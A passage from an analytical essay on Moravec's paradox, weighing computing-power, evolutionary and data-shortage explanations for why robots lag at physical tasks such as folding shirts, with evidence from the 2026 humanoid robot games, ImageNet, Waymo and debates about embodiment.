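Moravec thought that chess supported his estimate of the brain's computing power. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, processed chess moves at a rate equivalent to about 3 million MIPS, a thirtieth of that estimate. Moravec found it plausible that Kasparov could apply his brain to chess with an efficiency of one thirtieth. But he had no separate measurement of that efficiency, and one thirtieth is exactly the value needed to make the two figures agree. An efficiency of one three-thousandth would have been just as plausible and would have implied a brain a hundred times more powerful.

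The retina may also be a poor basis for estimating the brain's computing power. In the *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper* (1998), Anders Sandberg objected that the retina is flat, highly optimized and repetitive, while the cortex is a dense three-dimensional network. Sandberg instead counted signals between groups of cortical cells and got 10¹⁶ operations a second, a hundred times Moravec's figure. Moravec replied that the retina might pack in more computation than other tissue because vision matters so much, or less because it has to be transparent.

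Carlsmith (2020) revisited the question in *How Much Computational Power It Takes to Match the Human Brain*, after consulting more than 30 experts. Besides detecting edges and motion, the only tasks Moravec had assumed, the retina anticipates movement, adapts to changes in light and signals when something expected fails to appear. Neural networks that predict the retina's output suggest that it performs 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ operations a second, though Carlsmith was very unsure of these numbers. Scaling up to the whole brain could multiply them by anything from a thousand to a million, depending on whether one compares cells, connections, mass or energy use. Carlsmith put more weight on a count of signals between nerve cells, which gave 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ operations a second for the whole brain. He thought 10¹⁵ was more likely than not to be enough to match the brain, given the right software.

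Moravec's 10¹⁴ is thus a reasonable guess, but it could easily be wrong by a factor of a hundred.

The more serious objection is that the programs may have lacked something other than speed. John McCarthy, a founder of AI research and Moravec's adviser, raised it within weeks of the 1976 essay, in *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE"* (1976). He used Moravec's own figures to calculate how long a PDP-10 would need to analyse one picture completely. A thousand operations at 160 seconds each would take 160,000 seconds, or about 44 hours. Moravec had already used several times that much computer time. If speed were the only obstacle, he should have been able to show a program that saw as well as a person, only very slowly, but no one had such a program. McCarthy doubted that even a billion times more power would guarantee human-level vision with the ideas of the time, although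 he conceded that the shortest path to AI might well include Moravec's million-fold increase.

Moravec partly answered this in 1976, when he argued that computing power also helps researchers find better programs, because they can test and compare many impractical schemes. This is literally true of modern neural networks, since the search for good weights requires running the network a huge number of times and takes far more computation than using it once. A researcher in 1976 could have waited 44 hours for a picture, but the training would have taken too long. On this version of the argument, the early laboratories did lack computing power, but Moravec should have estimated the power needed to find a program rather than to run one.

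The economist Robin Hanson raised a related doubt in the 1998 commentary. Moravec's examples of progress that followed computer speed were chess, image analysis, speech and handwriting. According to Hanson, many AI researchers had long avoided these fields because they believed computing power was the bottleneck. They preferred problems where they thought programs lacked knowledge, and faster hardware might do little for those. Moravec answered that human intuition needs both trillions of operations a second and "Terabytes of accumulated knowledge". He thereby conceded much of the objection, because faster hardware does not supply the knowledge.

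### What faster hardware has shown

Moravec's hardware forecast has held up well. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI chips, estimates that the average dollar spent on them at the end of 2025 bought about 1.4 × 10¹² bit-operations a second, a unit that multiplies the number of operations by the number of bits in each value. At 16 bits per value, a common size, that is about 9 × 10¹⁰ operations a second per dollar, or nearly 10¹⁴ for $1,000. Hardware therefore reached Moravec's figure for the brain several years before his deadline. The comparison favors him in some ways, because it uses the chips' peak speed, leaves out the cost of the rest of the computer and treats simple arithmetic on short numbers as equivalent to general instructions.

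Robots can now carry this much power. In August 2025 NVIDIA released Jetson Thor, a computer for robots that performs up to 2,070 trillion operations a second on 4-bit numbers. By the same conversion, this is about 5 × 10¹⁴ operations a second on 16-bit numbers, five times Moravec's estimate for the human brain. TechRepublic's *Nvidia's Jetson AGX Thor 'Robot Brain' Is Now Available* gives the price of the production model as $2,999.

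Robots with human abilities have not arrived with the hardware. A year later, Newman (2026) wrote in *14 Reasons Robotics is Hard* that almost all visible progress in AI was in work that can be done on a computer, while robots were mostly confined to test facilities and demonstration videos. The Fugaku supercomputer already performed about 4 × 10¹⁷ operations a second in 2020, according to Carlsmith, which is above the top of his main range for the brain. McCarthy's test therefore applies again, even if Moravec's estimate was too low and robots need a hundred or a thousand times more power. If processing speed were all that robots lacked, someone with a supercomputer should have been able to demonstrate a robot as dexterous as a person, at least in slow motion.

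Moravec's forecast order has been partly right. Computers mastered arithmetic, chess and theorem proving before hand-eye coordination, as he predicted. But he placed social interaction alongside locomotion among the last skills they would master, and language models learned to hold a conversation well before robots could do housework. Text conversation is only part of social interaction, so this contradicts his forecast only partly. The date by which he expected computers to master the last skills is still about two decades away.

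### The genome and the learner

If machines now have enough computing power, the brain's remaining advantages must come from somewhere else. Erdil divides the possible sources of an advantage into computation, data and algorithms. The brain has about 100 trillion synapses, the connections between its nerve cells. If each passes on between 1 and 100 signals a second, and each signal counts as one operation, the brain performs 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁶ operations a second. A person lives for about a billion seconds before the age of 30:

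10¹⁴ to 10¹⁶ operations a second × 10⁹ seconds = 10²³ to 10²⁵ operations

This is the brain's equivalent of training computation. Erdil wrote in 2024 that the leading AI systems already used more computation than this and far more data than a person ever receives. Since people were still better at many things, the brain must have better algorithms for them. Carlsmith thinks nerve cells fire only 0.1 to 1 times a second on average, which would mean the brain uses less computation and its algorithms are even better.

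The brain's advantage is confined to some tasks. Many language models can read 50,000 words in ten seconds and then answer difficult questions about them, which no human can do. Erdil therefore uses evolution to explain why the brain has excellent algorithms for seeing and grasping but not for reading at speed.

Parents cannot genetically pass on what they have learned, and the genome is much too small to hold a finished brain's contents. At one byte per synapse, the brain's connections would take up 100 terabytes. The genome has 3 billion base pairs, each of which is one of four possibilities and so carries 2 bits, for a total of 750 megabytes. Erdil converts the same number of base pairs to only 400 megabytes, but the error does not affect the argument, because the brain's connections would still need more than 100,000 times as much space as the genome has.

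Zador (2019), in *A critique of pure learning*, reaches a similar result by counting only which cells connect to which. Picking one cell out of 10¹¹ takes log₂ 10¹¹ ≈ 37 bits, so listing 10¹⁴ connections takes about 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits, some 600,000 times what the genome can hold. Moravec remarked in 1998 that people have 100 billion nerve cells but only a few billion bits of genome. This fits poorly with his claim that the brain stores a billion years of experience, since the genome passes less than a gigabyte to each generation.

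Erdil concludes that the genome can specify the brain's general layout, its method of learning and some basic instincts, but not its weights. Natural selection is like an engineer who designs a network and its training procedure, while the training takes place during a lifetime. On this view, evolutionarily old skills are hard to reproduce because the brain learns them with a design that selection has had a very long time to improve.

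Zador, a neuroscientist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, accepts the same limit but gives innate ability a larger role. A colt can walk within hours of birth, and spiders can hunt from the start. Deer mice of one species, raised by foster mothers of another, still dig the kind of burrow their biological parents dig. None of these animals has had time to learn much. Natural selection should favour innate abilities, since an animal that needs a month to become competent may die before then. In people, innate ability and learning usually work together. Infants can tell faces apart soon after birth, for example, but have to learn whose face is whose.

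Zador describes evolution as an outer loop of optimization and learning as an inner loop. When an artificial network starts with random weights, its training has to do the work of both. This changes the comparison of training budgets, because Erdil's billion seconds cover only the inner loop. The outer loop drew on the lives of what Zador calls "countless quadrillions of individuals". A network may need far more examples than a child partly because it doesn't inherit the results of evolution.

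In *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024) used artificial networks to test whether so small a genome can carry a specific skill, as opposed to a general talent for learning. They trained a network with about 600,000 weights to recognize handwritten digits, which it did with 98% accuracy. They also trained a smaller network, the "genome", with about 2,000 parameters. Given the labels of any two units in the large network, the small one produced a weight for the connection between them. The researchers used these weights to fill in the large network, trained that network a little more, refitted the small one to the result and repeated the cycle. In the end, a large network filled in this way got 94% of digits right before any training of its own. With a genome about a thousandth the size of the large network, it still got 79%.

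So Erdil goes a little too far in ruling out inherited weights, because a short set of wiring rules can produce weights that already work. But these networks were compressed a few hundred or a thousand times, whereas the human genome would need a factor of more than 100,000. The head start also did little for learning in general. The digit genome did not help a network learn to recognize clothes, and on a harder set of colour pictures, Shuvaev and colleagues found that the networks started out better but improved no faster than usual. These results fit Zador's picture of innate skills better than Erdil's picture of a superior learner, though the experiments were too simple to rule out Erdil's.

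### Why strong selection could make a skill look easy

Moravec explains why old skills feel easy by saying that people are unaware of them, while Erdil's explanation is based on how much people vary. When a skill has mattered for survival over a long period, selection removes most of the genetic differences that affect it. No one has a metabolism ten times as efficient as their neighbour's. Selection has hardly acted on the ability to do mathematical research, so some people may be ten times as productive as others for genetic reasons. Erdil suggests that people judge a task's difficulty by how far the best performers are ahead of the average person, or of themselves. Nearly everyone walks about equally well, so walking looks easy, while chess looks hard because grandmasters are so far ahead.

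This leads to a testable rule. If two groups of people have had the same amount of training in two tasks, machines should first master the task with the larger gap between the best and the average performers. Erdil uses this rule and the supply of data to guess which jobs AI will take over first.

This account of how people judge difficulty is incomplete. No one can factor a hundred-digit number in their head, so the best and the average person do equally badly, yet everyone considers the task hard, even though computers can do it. Low variation makes a task look easy only when most people succeed. Practice is a further complication, because nearly everyone walks and looks at things all day. Erdil's condition about equal training is meant to deal with this, but it is hard to satisfy because no adults have had only a hundred hours of practice at seeing.

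The rule does improve on Moravec's original argument in one way, because it helps explain the mixed correlations between human and machine difficulty. Erdil thinks brains and artificial networks work on broadly similar principles, so people and machines should find the same things hard unless natural selection has given people special help. Within word puzzles, a recent skill, the questions that are harder for people are to some extent also harder for machines. This does not hold when logic, also a recent skill, is compared with counting objects in a picture, which relies on very old brain machinery. But the pattern has other possible explanations, since the questions also differ in whether the model receives text or an image.

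### Communication, reasoning and specialization

Erdil offers a counterexample to Moravec's idea that older skills are harder for computers to match. Basic communication is very old, but computers exchange information far faster than people do. Erdil argues that evolution refines a skill only if selection for it is strong as well as long-lasting. An animal that communicates well gains little if the rest of its species communicates badly, so the skill improved slowly until human culture took off.

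The answer is reasonable, but once the strength of selection can vary, one can explain any exception by saying that selection must have been weak. Erdil's only independent measure of that strength is the variation between people. The counterexample is also weaker than it looks, because it compares bandwidth, and sending bits down a wire is a different task from working out what another animal means or intends.

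In *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, Narayanan calls the evolutionary explanation highly dubious and complains that AI researchers have often invented stories about the brain without any background in neuroscience or evolutionary biology. He is right that Moravec presented no biological measurements to show that reasoning is poorly optimized or that vision is close to its best possible design. His complaint about credentials is weaker, since Zador is a neuroscientist and quotes the same passage from *Mind Children* with approval. But Zador does not test the passage's claims either. His evidence shows that animals inherit a good deal of skill, but not that the age of a skill determines how hard it is to engineer.

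Narayanan also doubts that abstract reasoning is a separate skill. Moravec wrote that reasoning works only because much older sensorimotor knowledge supports it. If so, a machine without that knowledge should reason badly, and an engineer cannot achieve human-level reasoning by copying only the recently evolved part. Narayanan points out that programs like STRIPS worked only in narrow worlds with complete rules and failed elsewhere because they lacked common sense. He thinks Moravec mistook success in such worlds for success at reasoning.

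Language models have made it harder to maintain Moravec's view that reasoning rests on knowledge gained through perception and movement. They reason in ordinary language about a wide range of subjects, and on *Humanity's First Exam* they did better in mathematics than in vision. Evidently a system can reason well without seeing equally well and without ever having had a body. Reasoning may still depend on such knowledge, because the models may have picked it up second-hand. They learned from text by people who do have bodies, and that text is full of facts about what fits in a cupboard or breaks when dropped.

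Machines gained language and a great deal of reasoning while a mouse's physical abilities were still out of reach. Zador expected a different order in 2019, when he suggested that language and reason might be fairly easy to add once machines had the intelligence of a mouse. The actual order fits Moravec's claim that abstract thought is not intrinsically difficult, but it counts against the idea that engineers have to build the abilities that evolved earlier first.

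Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, extend the evolutionary explanation by arguing that human intelligence is not general. Evolution specialized people for survival in the physical world, and they feel general only because they cannot perceive what they are unable to do. Even Magnus Carlsen, widely considered the greatest chess player ever, is bad at chess compared with a modern chess program. On this view, the paradox comes mostly from judging AI against human abilities, which are themselves odd and uneven.

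Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk have objected that this confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence, meaning competence at every possible task. They argue that a brain could in principle learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that real brains have little of any of these and can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. The reply is more relevant to Moravec's paradox than the objection is, because the paradox concerns what people can do in practice, such as how well they play chess, rather than what a brain could learn in unlimited time.

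The argument is nearly circular, though, as support for the evolutionary explanation. Goldfeder and colleagues cite the paradox as a sign that evolution specialized people, then use that specialization to explain the paradox. To avoid this, the argument would need a measure of what evolution prepared people for that does not depend on which tasks are hard for machines.

### Evidence that could separate the explanations

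The evolutionary account is difficult to test because old skills differ from recent ones in several ways besides age. Seeing and grasping are old, but they also leave few written records, reach a computer as images or sensor readings, and often have no answer that a program can check. Mathematics is recent, but it is also written down, made of symbols and easy to check. Most familiar examples of the paradox therefore fit every explanation equally well. The useful cases are those in which a skill's age and the other factors lead to different predictions about how hard the skill is for AI.

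Literate adults read print without effort, but writing is only about five thousand years old, so practice must be able to make a skill feel easy without help from evolution. According to Moravec, good programs for reading most printed text appeared at the end of the 1980s, on computers with about 10 MIPS. If machines struggled with whatever feels effortless to people, reading print should have been among the last things they learned. Its early arrival supports the view that a skill's difficulty for machines depends on its evolutionary age rather than on how effortless it feels. But printed letters are also a small, fixed set of shapes, which would make them easy for a program in any case.

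Object recognition in photographs is evidence against the evolutionary account. It is a very old skill, yet machines improved at it dramatically around 2012, once researchers combined deep neural networks with graphics processors. Narayanan notes that the main ideas behind those networks dated from the 1980s. Researchers did not have to rediscover what evolution had designed over half a billion years. An advocate of the evolutionary account can answer, as Erdil does, that the networks needed vastly more labelled pictures than a child does, so data made up for a worse design. On this view, the number of examples a machine needs is a better test than its final score.

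Some physical skills are much older than others. Animals walked on land hundreds of millions of years before primates had grasping hands. If a skill's age decided how hard it is for robots, walking should be harder than handling objects. But according to The Conversation's *Humanoid robots can sprint and box* (2026), the real test for these robots is doing the laundry. Folding a shirt is a recent task that depends on fairly recent hands, yet it seems to be harder for robots than the far older skill of running. This is a problem for the simple version of Moravec's argument. Erdil could say that selection on the human hand was short but intense, though he would need evidence for this that does not come from robots.

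A cleaner experiment would compare how quickly people and machines learn. Researchers could teach both to sort two kinds of picture, one showing things that mattered to our ancestors, such as faces or animals, and the other showing artificial patterns of equal complexity, and count how many examples each learner needed to reach the same accuracy. If evolution gives people their advantage, it should be large for faces and animals and smaller for the patterns. If people are better at learning from few examples in general, the advantage should be about the same for both. The main obstacle is that adults have been looking at faces all their lives. Studies of newborns and of animals raised under controlled conditions avoid this problem, and Zador cites one in which monkeys that had never seen a face preferred faces the first time they saw any.

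## Missing data and the difficulty of physical work

Robots learned to run before they learned to fold shirts, although running is by far the older skill. The data account of Moravec's paradox can explain this order because it doesn't depend on a skill's age. It holds that machines do well at a task when they have a huge number of examples of it, and badly when examples are scarce. A large amount of text records the results of human reasoning, often with many of the intermediate steps. Almost nobody records how hard they squeezed a cup, how it felt when it began to slip or how they adjusted their grip.

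Most people could not write down how they keep a bicycle upright or pick out a friend in a crowd. Knowledge that people use but cannot fully put into words is called tacit knowledge. The philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote in 1966 that "we can know more than we can tell". In 2014 the economist David Autor called this Polanyi's paradox and used it to explain which jobs computers had taken over. Programmers had to spell out every rule, so computers replaced people in routine office work, but not in work that relied on judgement, persuasion or manual skill.

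Polanyi's paradox is broader than Moravec's, and part of it no longer holds. Writing a persuasive paragraph also depends on tacit knowledge, since good writers cannot state all the rules they follow. Language models learned to do it anyway because they could learn from the finished paragraphs. But no one can work out from a folded shirt how the fingers moved or how hard they pulled. The lack of such records therefore holds machines back more than people's inability to explain their skills.

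### The size of the gap

Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, has put a number on the shortage. Goldberg (2025), in *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year "Data Gap"*, estimates that a person would need about 100,000 years to get through the text and images behind a large vision-language model, which is a language model that also accepts pictures. If it were all text, and the person read 240 words a minute day and night, that would be:

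240 × 60 × 24 × 365 ≈ 126 million words a year

126 million × 100,000 years ≈ 12.6 trillion words

A robot model needs video matched with the robot's motor commands. The largest such dataset reported by August 2025 held about one year of this data. Some newer or more specialized collections are bigger. According to IBM's *The data gap that's holding back robotics*, the data supplier Scale AI gathered more than 100,000 hours of robot data in one year. People's Daily's *A closer look at second World Humanoid Robot Games* (2026) gives figures for the robot hands of the Chinese company AgiBot and for a public dataset from the Games, a contest held in Beijing in August 2026.

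| Collection | Years of continuous reading, viewing or operation |
|---|---|
| Text and images for a large vision-language model | About 100,000 |
| All videos on YouTube | About 35,000 |
| Package-sorting robots of Ambi Robotics, over four years | 22 |
| Scale AI, one year of collecting (100,000 hours) | 11 |
| AgiBot's hands (50,000 hours) | 6 |
| Largest set of remote-control recordings, August 2025 | About 1 |
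| World Humanoid Robot Games (2,500 hours) | 0.3 |

Goldberg said that, at a rate of one year of data per year, it would take 100,000 years to give a robot as much training data as ChatGPT. The forecast depends heavily on that rate. At Scale AI's pace, it would take nearly 9,000 years, or about 13 years if the amount collected doubled every year from there.

Years are also a crude measure of data, because an hour of reading and an hour of towel-folding provide different information. Ambi's 22 years of data come from machines that do one job, so a robot would learn little about kitchens from them. Around five million industrial robots are in use worldwide, but most repeat the same few motions, and Goldberg notes that companies save little of the data.

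A bigger weakness in the data account is that it explains why machines lack physical skills but not why people need so few examples to acquire them. A two-year-old who is awake for twelve hours a day has had one year of waking experience, about the same as the largest set of remote-control recordings in 2025, and can pick up almost anything within reach. A year of experience is very little for today's training methods but plenty for a toddler, who feels everything it touches, chooses what to try next and has a brain that evolution prepared for the job.

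### Folding a shirt

Laundry is a good test because it requires no unusual strength or speed. In the Games' household contest, folding clothes was worth 100 of the 300 points (Tao, 2026, *Robots make beds, shelve books as China's robot games leave stadium*). A robot can fail at this task either because its body is inadequate or because it has not learned how to use it.

Teleoperation, in which a person controls a robot remotely, helps show whether the robot fails because of its hands or its software. If a person can fold a shirt by controlling the robot, the hands are good enough, and the robot's failures when it works on its own come from its software. If the person fails too, the hands are the more likely cause, though the controls may also be clumsy or give the person no sense of touch.

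The robot first has to see the shirt. A crumpled shirt has no fixed outline, and the collar or a sleeve may be hidden underneath. Newman counts picking an object out of a crowded scene and working out where to grasp it among the unsolved problems in computer vision. The robot's hands can also block its view. *叠衣服做家务 人形机器人开启赛前冲刺训练 记者探营* (王, 高 and colleagues, 2026), a report from a training site, describes one team at the Games that put cameras on both the head and the hands of its robot. A person looking at the same pictures would usually know where the collar was, so most failures at this step come from inadequate learning.

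Next, the fingers must grip the cloth, ideally without picking up the layer below. A human hand has roughly two dozen degrees of freedom, or separate ways its joints can bend, and about 17,000 touch sensors. Some robot hands have 27 degrees of freedom, and some companies have fit thousands of sensors into one fingertip. But according to Newman, none of these sensors can withstand heavy use, and no robot hand matches the human combination of flexibility, strength, sensitivity and reliability.

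This is a hardware problem, but it matters less for shirts than one might expect. People already teleoperate robots to fold towels and collect training data, so the robots' hands are capable of folding. Touch may also matter less than expected. Benjie Holson, a roboticist who devised household challenges for humanoid robots, had assumed that inserting a key and spreading peanut butter required a sense of force. In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots, and they beat it*, he describes learning that the company Physical Intelligence had done both with cameras alone, by training on more demonstrations.

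Then the robot needs a plan. A language model can easily list the folds in the right order, but working out how two arms should move without pulling the shirt out of shape is harder, and a robot on legs also has to keep its balance. Joydeep Biswas of the University of Texas at Austin said in a discussion published by AIhub (2026) that a robot with a stable, wheeled base can often plan using only positions, such as where a block is and where it should go. He said a humanoid also has to plan forces, speeds and accelerations, so there are far more combinations to search. A designer can avoid much of this difficulty by putting the robot on wheels, as the company X-Humanoid did with the machine it entered in the household contest.

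While the robot folds, the cloth may slip. A person feels this at once and grips harder. Without touch sensors, a robot can respond only after the slip has become visible, so better hardware would help. The robot would also need to learn how to respond, which is difficult in simulation because friction depends on microscopic details of the two surfaces. Goldberg writes that an error of less than a millimetre can make a robot drop a glass of water.

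Finally, some attempts will go wrong, and the robot has to notice the problem, such as an inside-out sleeve, and start again. Demonstrations mainly show successful folding, so they contain few examples of recovery, which can greatly improve the success rate. Suppose that folding a shirt takes 50 movements and each succeeds 99% of the time. If a single mistake ruins the job, the robot succeeds 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 61% of the time. If it can notice and repair nine out of ten mistakes, only one movement in a thousand leaves an unrepaired mistake, and the success rate rises to 0.999⁵⁰ ≈ 95%.

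Even a low error rate adds up over a full day. Rachman, Lemon and Brady (2026) point out in *What "Safe Robot" Means* that a robot that is right 99% of the time makes 100 mistakes in 10,000 movements, which could be costly in a factory and deadly in a hospital.

Hammering a nail, unlike folding a shirt, seems to be mainly a hardware problem. Karen Liu, a computer scientist at Stanford, explains in Nature Portfolio's *博尔特也拦不住这届机器人，但它们还不会钉钉子* (2026) that too little of a robot's gripper touches the tool, which makes it hard to apply force. More training data would not enlarge the contact area. At the Games, some robots missed the nail even when a team member wearing control gloves steered every movement. Poor planning by the robot cannot have caused those misses, but they are not conclusive evidence of a hardware problem, since the operators may have missed because they could not feel the hammer.

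### How robots learn to move

A typical robot model is a neural network that takes in camera images, current joint positions and an instruction, and produces the next motor commands. The most direct way to train it is imitation. A person remotely operates the robot through the task, hundreds of times if necessary, while a computer records the images and commands. Training then adjusts the network so that its commands come closer to the person's. The recordings provide accurate data from a real robot in contact with real objects, but a person has to produce every minute of them.

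Simulation is much cheaper. A simulated robot can fall over a million times without breaking anything, so developers can use reinforcement learning. Biswas says that most modern humanoids now walk with controllers trained in simulation and transferred to the real machine. Han Gang, who works on motion control at the Beijing Innovation Center of Humanoid Robotics, similarly says in *赛场照见人形机器人新跨越* (孙 and 华, 2026) that no one designed the running style at the Games, which emerged from millions of rounds in a virtual world. The style reduces both the strain on the joints and the heat they lose.

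Training in simulation works for running because simulators reproduce a hard foot on hard ground fairly well. They are unreliable for hands, which bend soft things and touch objects at many changing points. A robot may therefore fold a simulated shirt perfectly but fail with a real one. Roboticists call this the sim-to-real gap, and Goldberg describes accurately simulating how robots handle objects as a grand challenge for the field.

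Many people have posted videos of themselves cooking and folding laundry, but these only partly make up for the shortage. Software can only roughly recover the three-dimensional path of each finger from flat video, and the picture does not directly show how hard the finger pressed. Teams combine whatever data they can get. The co-founder of one company at the Games told 王 and colleagues that its model used five kinds: material from the internet, recordings of people working without a robot, simulations, teleoperation and the robot's own test runs.

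The data account predicts that robots should learn to run before they learn to fold, because developers can generate as much running data as they want but very little folding data. The simple evolutionary account predicts the opposite order. This favours the data account, but not decisively, because running on a track is also a more uniform task. Liu notes that a sprinting or backflipping robot can follow a preset path, with the turning force each joint needs known for every millisecond. Folding a shirt can't be planned this way because the shirt lands differently each time.

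Better robot bodies also helped. Han told People's Daily that joints with more turning force had spread through the industry within a year, along with lighter materials and batteries that deliver power faster. Data explains only part of the drop in the winning 100-metre time, from 21.5 seconds in 2025 to 8.64 seconds in 2026.

### What robots could do in 2026

The many videos of robots doing housework tell viewers little about how often the robots succeed. Newman notes that a clip may show the one success in a hundred attempts, the room may have been free of anything the robot cannot handle, and cuts may hide pauses and failures. A video can show that a robot completed a task at least once, but measuring its success rate requires a fixed set of tasks and a count of the failures.

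According to the best-known overall figure, robots fail at about 88% of household tasks. The figure comes from Stanford University's 2026 AI Index, an annual survey of the field, which *Humanoid Robot Hype Meets an 88% Household Task Fail Rate* (Ticong, 2026) summarizes. This average depends heavily on which chores the testers pick and how long each one takes, and it dates from April at the latest, but it gives a rough idea of the gap between the videos and ordinary use.

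The Games came a few months later and had the advantage that the organizers, not the companies, set the tasks. They attracted 666 teams with 2,056 robots.

| Event | Result | Who controlled the robot |
|---|---|---|
| 100 metres | 8.64 seconds (human record: 9.58) | The robot |
| 1,500 metres | 2 minutes 22 seconds (human record: 3 minutes 26) | The robot |
| Driving screws with a power tool | 18 in five minutes | The robot |
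| Household chores | The runner-up finished every task | The robot |
| Hammering nails | Difficult, with some misses | A person, in at least some runs |

The races are weakest as evidence about everyday work. Jonathan Roberts, a robotics professor at Queensland University of Technology, observes that a sports display shows what a robot can do when everything is easy and goes right. Even then, stopping was a problem. OPB's *A robot sprinter shatters a 100-meter record again as sparks fly* (2026) includes a photograph of officials putting out a fire on a robot that hit the barrier at the end of the 100-metre final.

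The household contest was much closer to a real measurement. Thirty-eight teams had to tidy a living room, fold clothes, and wash and hang laundry in an apartment. Partway through, the robot had to stop on a spoken request, bring in a parcel and resume its work. Judges deducted points for collisions and dropped items, and halved the score for the whole run if a person stepped in. The second-placed robot, from Harbin Engineering University and a partner company, completed all the tasks by itself, according to the university's account in 赵 (2026), *世界人形机器人运动会上 "启元H1"家政赛道获佳绩*.

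That result is impressive, and it shows that robots can do laundry. But a contest placing doesn't measure how often a robot succeeds. The organizers had also built practice versions of the contest scenes at the main venue, where teams could collect data and train beforehand, so completing every chore in the apartment doesn't show that a robot could do the same in a stranger's home.

Wang Xingxing, the founder of the robot maker Unitree, considers this the industry's biggest bottleneck. In *Humanoid robot games put real-world skills to the test* (2026), a report by the Chinese news agency Xinhua, he says that success rates approach 100% in controlled settings with enough data, but can drop sharply when the object or the surroundings change. These are an insider's impressions rather than test results. He defines a breakthrough as a robot completing about 80% of everyday tasks in an unfamiliar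 place from simple spoken or written instructions. That definition is more useful because an independent tester could check it, though no robot at the Games had to meet that standard. In *Beyond new records, China's humanoid robots better integrate into life* (2026), also from Xinhua, Wang says that robots still need retraining for each new assignment.

Results are very different for narrow jobs. Goldberg, who co-founded Ambi Robotics, reports that its machines drop a package a few times an hour and that people help when this happens. The machines have sorted more than 100 million packages in 22 machine-years, or about 520 an hour. If "a few" means three, they drop about 0.6% of packages. This figure comes from years of paid work rather than a contest, but the machines face nearly the same task and surroundings all day.

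### Two hard tasks that yielded

Machines have caught up on some perceptual skills that once seemed out of reach, and how they did so helps explain why they had lagged. The turning point for recognizing objects in photographs was a 2012 contest based on ImageNet, a collection of pictures that online workers had sorted by hand. Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton at the University of Toronto used two graphics processors to train a neural network on 1.2 million of these pictures in 1,000 categories. The network could make five guesses for each new picture, and all five were wrong 15.3% of the time, compared with 26.2% for the next-best entry.

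The labels got around Polanyi's paradox because the workers could identify a terrier without explaining how they recognized it, and the network learned to recognize terriers from the labeled examples. But the result does not show that the data alone was responsible, because the processors were also new, and training such a network without them would have been very slow.

The network's success at recognizing images does not rule out an evolutionary advantage in people, since it had about 1,200 pictures for each category and a child needs only a handful. Training robots to work with their hands in the same way is harder, because a worker can label a photograph in seconds, but recording the folding of one towel takes a robot and an operator several minutes.

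Driving took longer. In 2004 DARPA, the US defence department's research agency, held a desert race for driverless vehicles, and none got further than about seven miles. Google began the project that became Waymo in 2009, and Waymo opened a driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020. In 2025 Waymo's own researchers compared the cars' crash rate over 56.7 million driverless miles with that of human drivers, and estimated that the cars had 85% fewer crashes involving serious injuries. The exact percentage is uncertain because such crashes are rare. The cars operate only in areas that Waymo has chosen, and remote staff guide them when something unfamiliar happens.

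Driving is little more than a century old, so evolution cannot have prepared anyone specifically for it. Yet people learn to drive in some tens of hours, while Waymo needed more than a decade. A supporter of the evolutionary account would say that learners already have the much older skills of seeing, judging distances and guessing what a pedestrian will do. A supporter of the data account would answer that hardly any sensor recordings of driving existed until companies sent out cars to make them. Both accounts can be right, because the first explains why people learn quickly and the second explains why machines took so long.

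Progress in self-driving is also a poor guide to how soon robots will do housework. A car's hardware already works, with little to control beyond steering, acceleration and braking, and people can collect data by driving it. Driving also mainly involves avoiding contact with objects, so it hardly depends on the physics of contact, where simulators and robot hands are weakest.

Goldberg says that Waymo combines learning from data with conventional engineering, in which people break a problem into parts and solve each with methods they fully understand. This combination made the cars good enough to start working, and the work then produced more data. He calls such a loop a "data flywheel" and thinks it is the safest way to close the gap for other robots over the next few years. He still expects systems that learn everything from data to win eventually, as they have in language.

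### Whether intelligence needs a body

If machines can acquire most intellectual skills without touching anything, this raises the question of whether a body matters for intelligence. Functionalists regard intelligence as information processing and hold that it does not matter what does the processing. Supporters of embodied cognition, including Brooks, hold that an intelligent agent has to interact with the real world.

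The embodied camp's best-known argument is the symbol grounding problem, which the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad set out in 1990. Someone trying to learn Chinese as a first language from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese would look up each word and find only more words, without ever learning what any of them means. Some words must connect to something other than words. According to the embodied camp, seeing and acting provide that connection, so "cup" means something to an agent that has lifted cups.

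*Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment* accepts that symbols need such a connection but denies that it has to be physical. The paper defines intelligence by four properties:

1. **Motivation** requires some way of telling better states from worse ones, which human feedback can supply.
2. **Prediction** needs no grounding at all, since language models predict text from its statistics.
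3. **Understanding of causes** comes from acting and observing the result, which an agent can do by running code.
4. **Learning from experience** requires a consistent environment with feedback, such as a game of chess or Go.

None of these requires a presence in the physical world. The paper describes a hypothetical agent on a server that must earn a set amount of money in a fixed time. The agent might sell code fixes and small programs, track which products earn the most, and make more of those. A human partner handles requests that the agent cannot, such as transferring money or getting past a website's bot detection.

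The argument is sound, but its conclusion depends mostly on how the paper defines intelligence. The definition lists no physical skills, so it is not surprising that an agent can have everything on the list without a body. The paper acknowledges that physical intuition may require embodiment, but says that intelligence does not require physical intuition. Brooks would reject that reply, because he thought of intelligence as the routine activity that fills most of a person's day. No experiment can settle this disagreement, because it depends on what one chooses to call intelligence.

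A stronger claim, that a machine cannot reason well without a body, is hard to defend now that language models reason well. People who hold this view can answer that the models get their grounding from text written by people with bodies, but that would mean a machine can reason well with indirect grounding and no body of its own.

Some researchers, including Yann LeCun, take a middle position and suggest that a virtual body in a simulated world would be enough. Robotics research suggests this would work for walking and running, because what a virtual body learns about them carries over to real legs. It would work less well for tasks that involve cloth and friction, which simulators model inaccurately. *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment* calls the limits of digital worlds a practical constraint, not a theoretical one. Until simulators improve, though, a robot will have to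 learn much of how to handle a shirt from real shirts.

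## Why language models miss simple questions about letters, pictures and everyday situations

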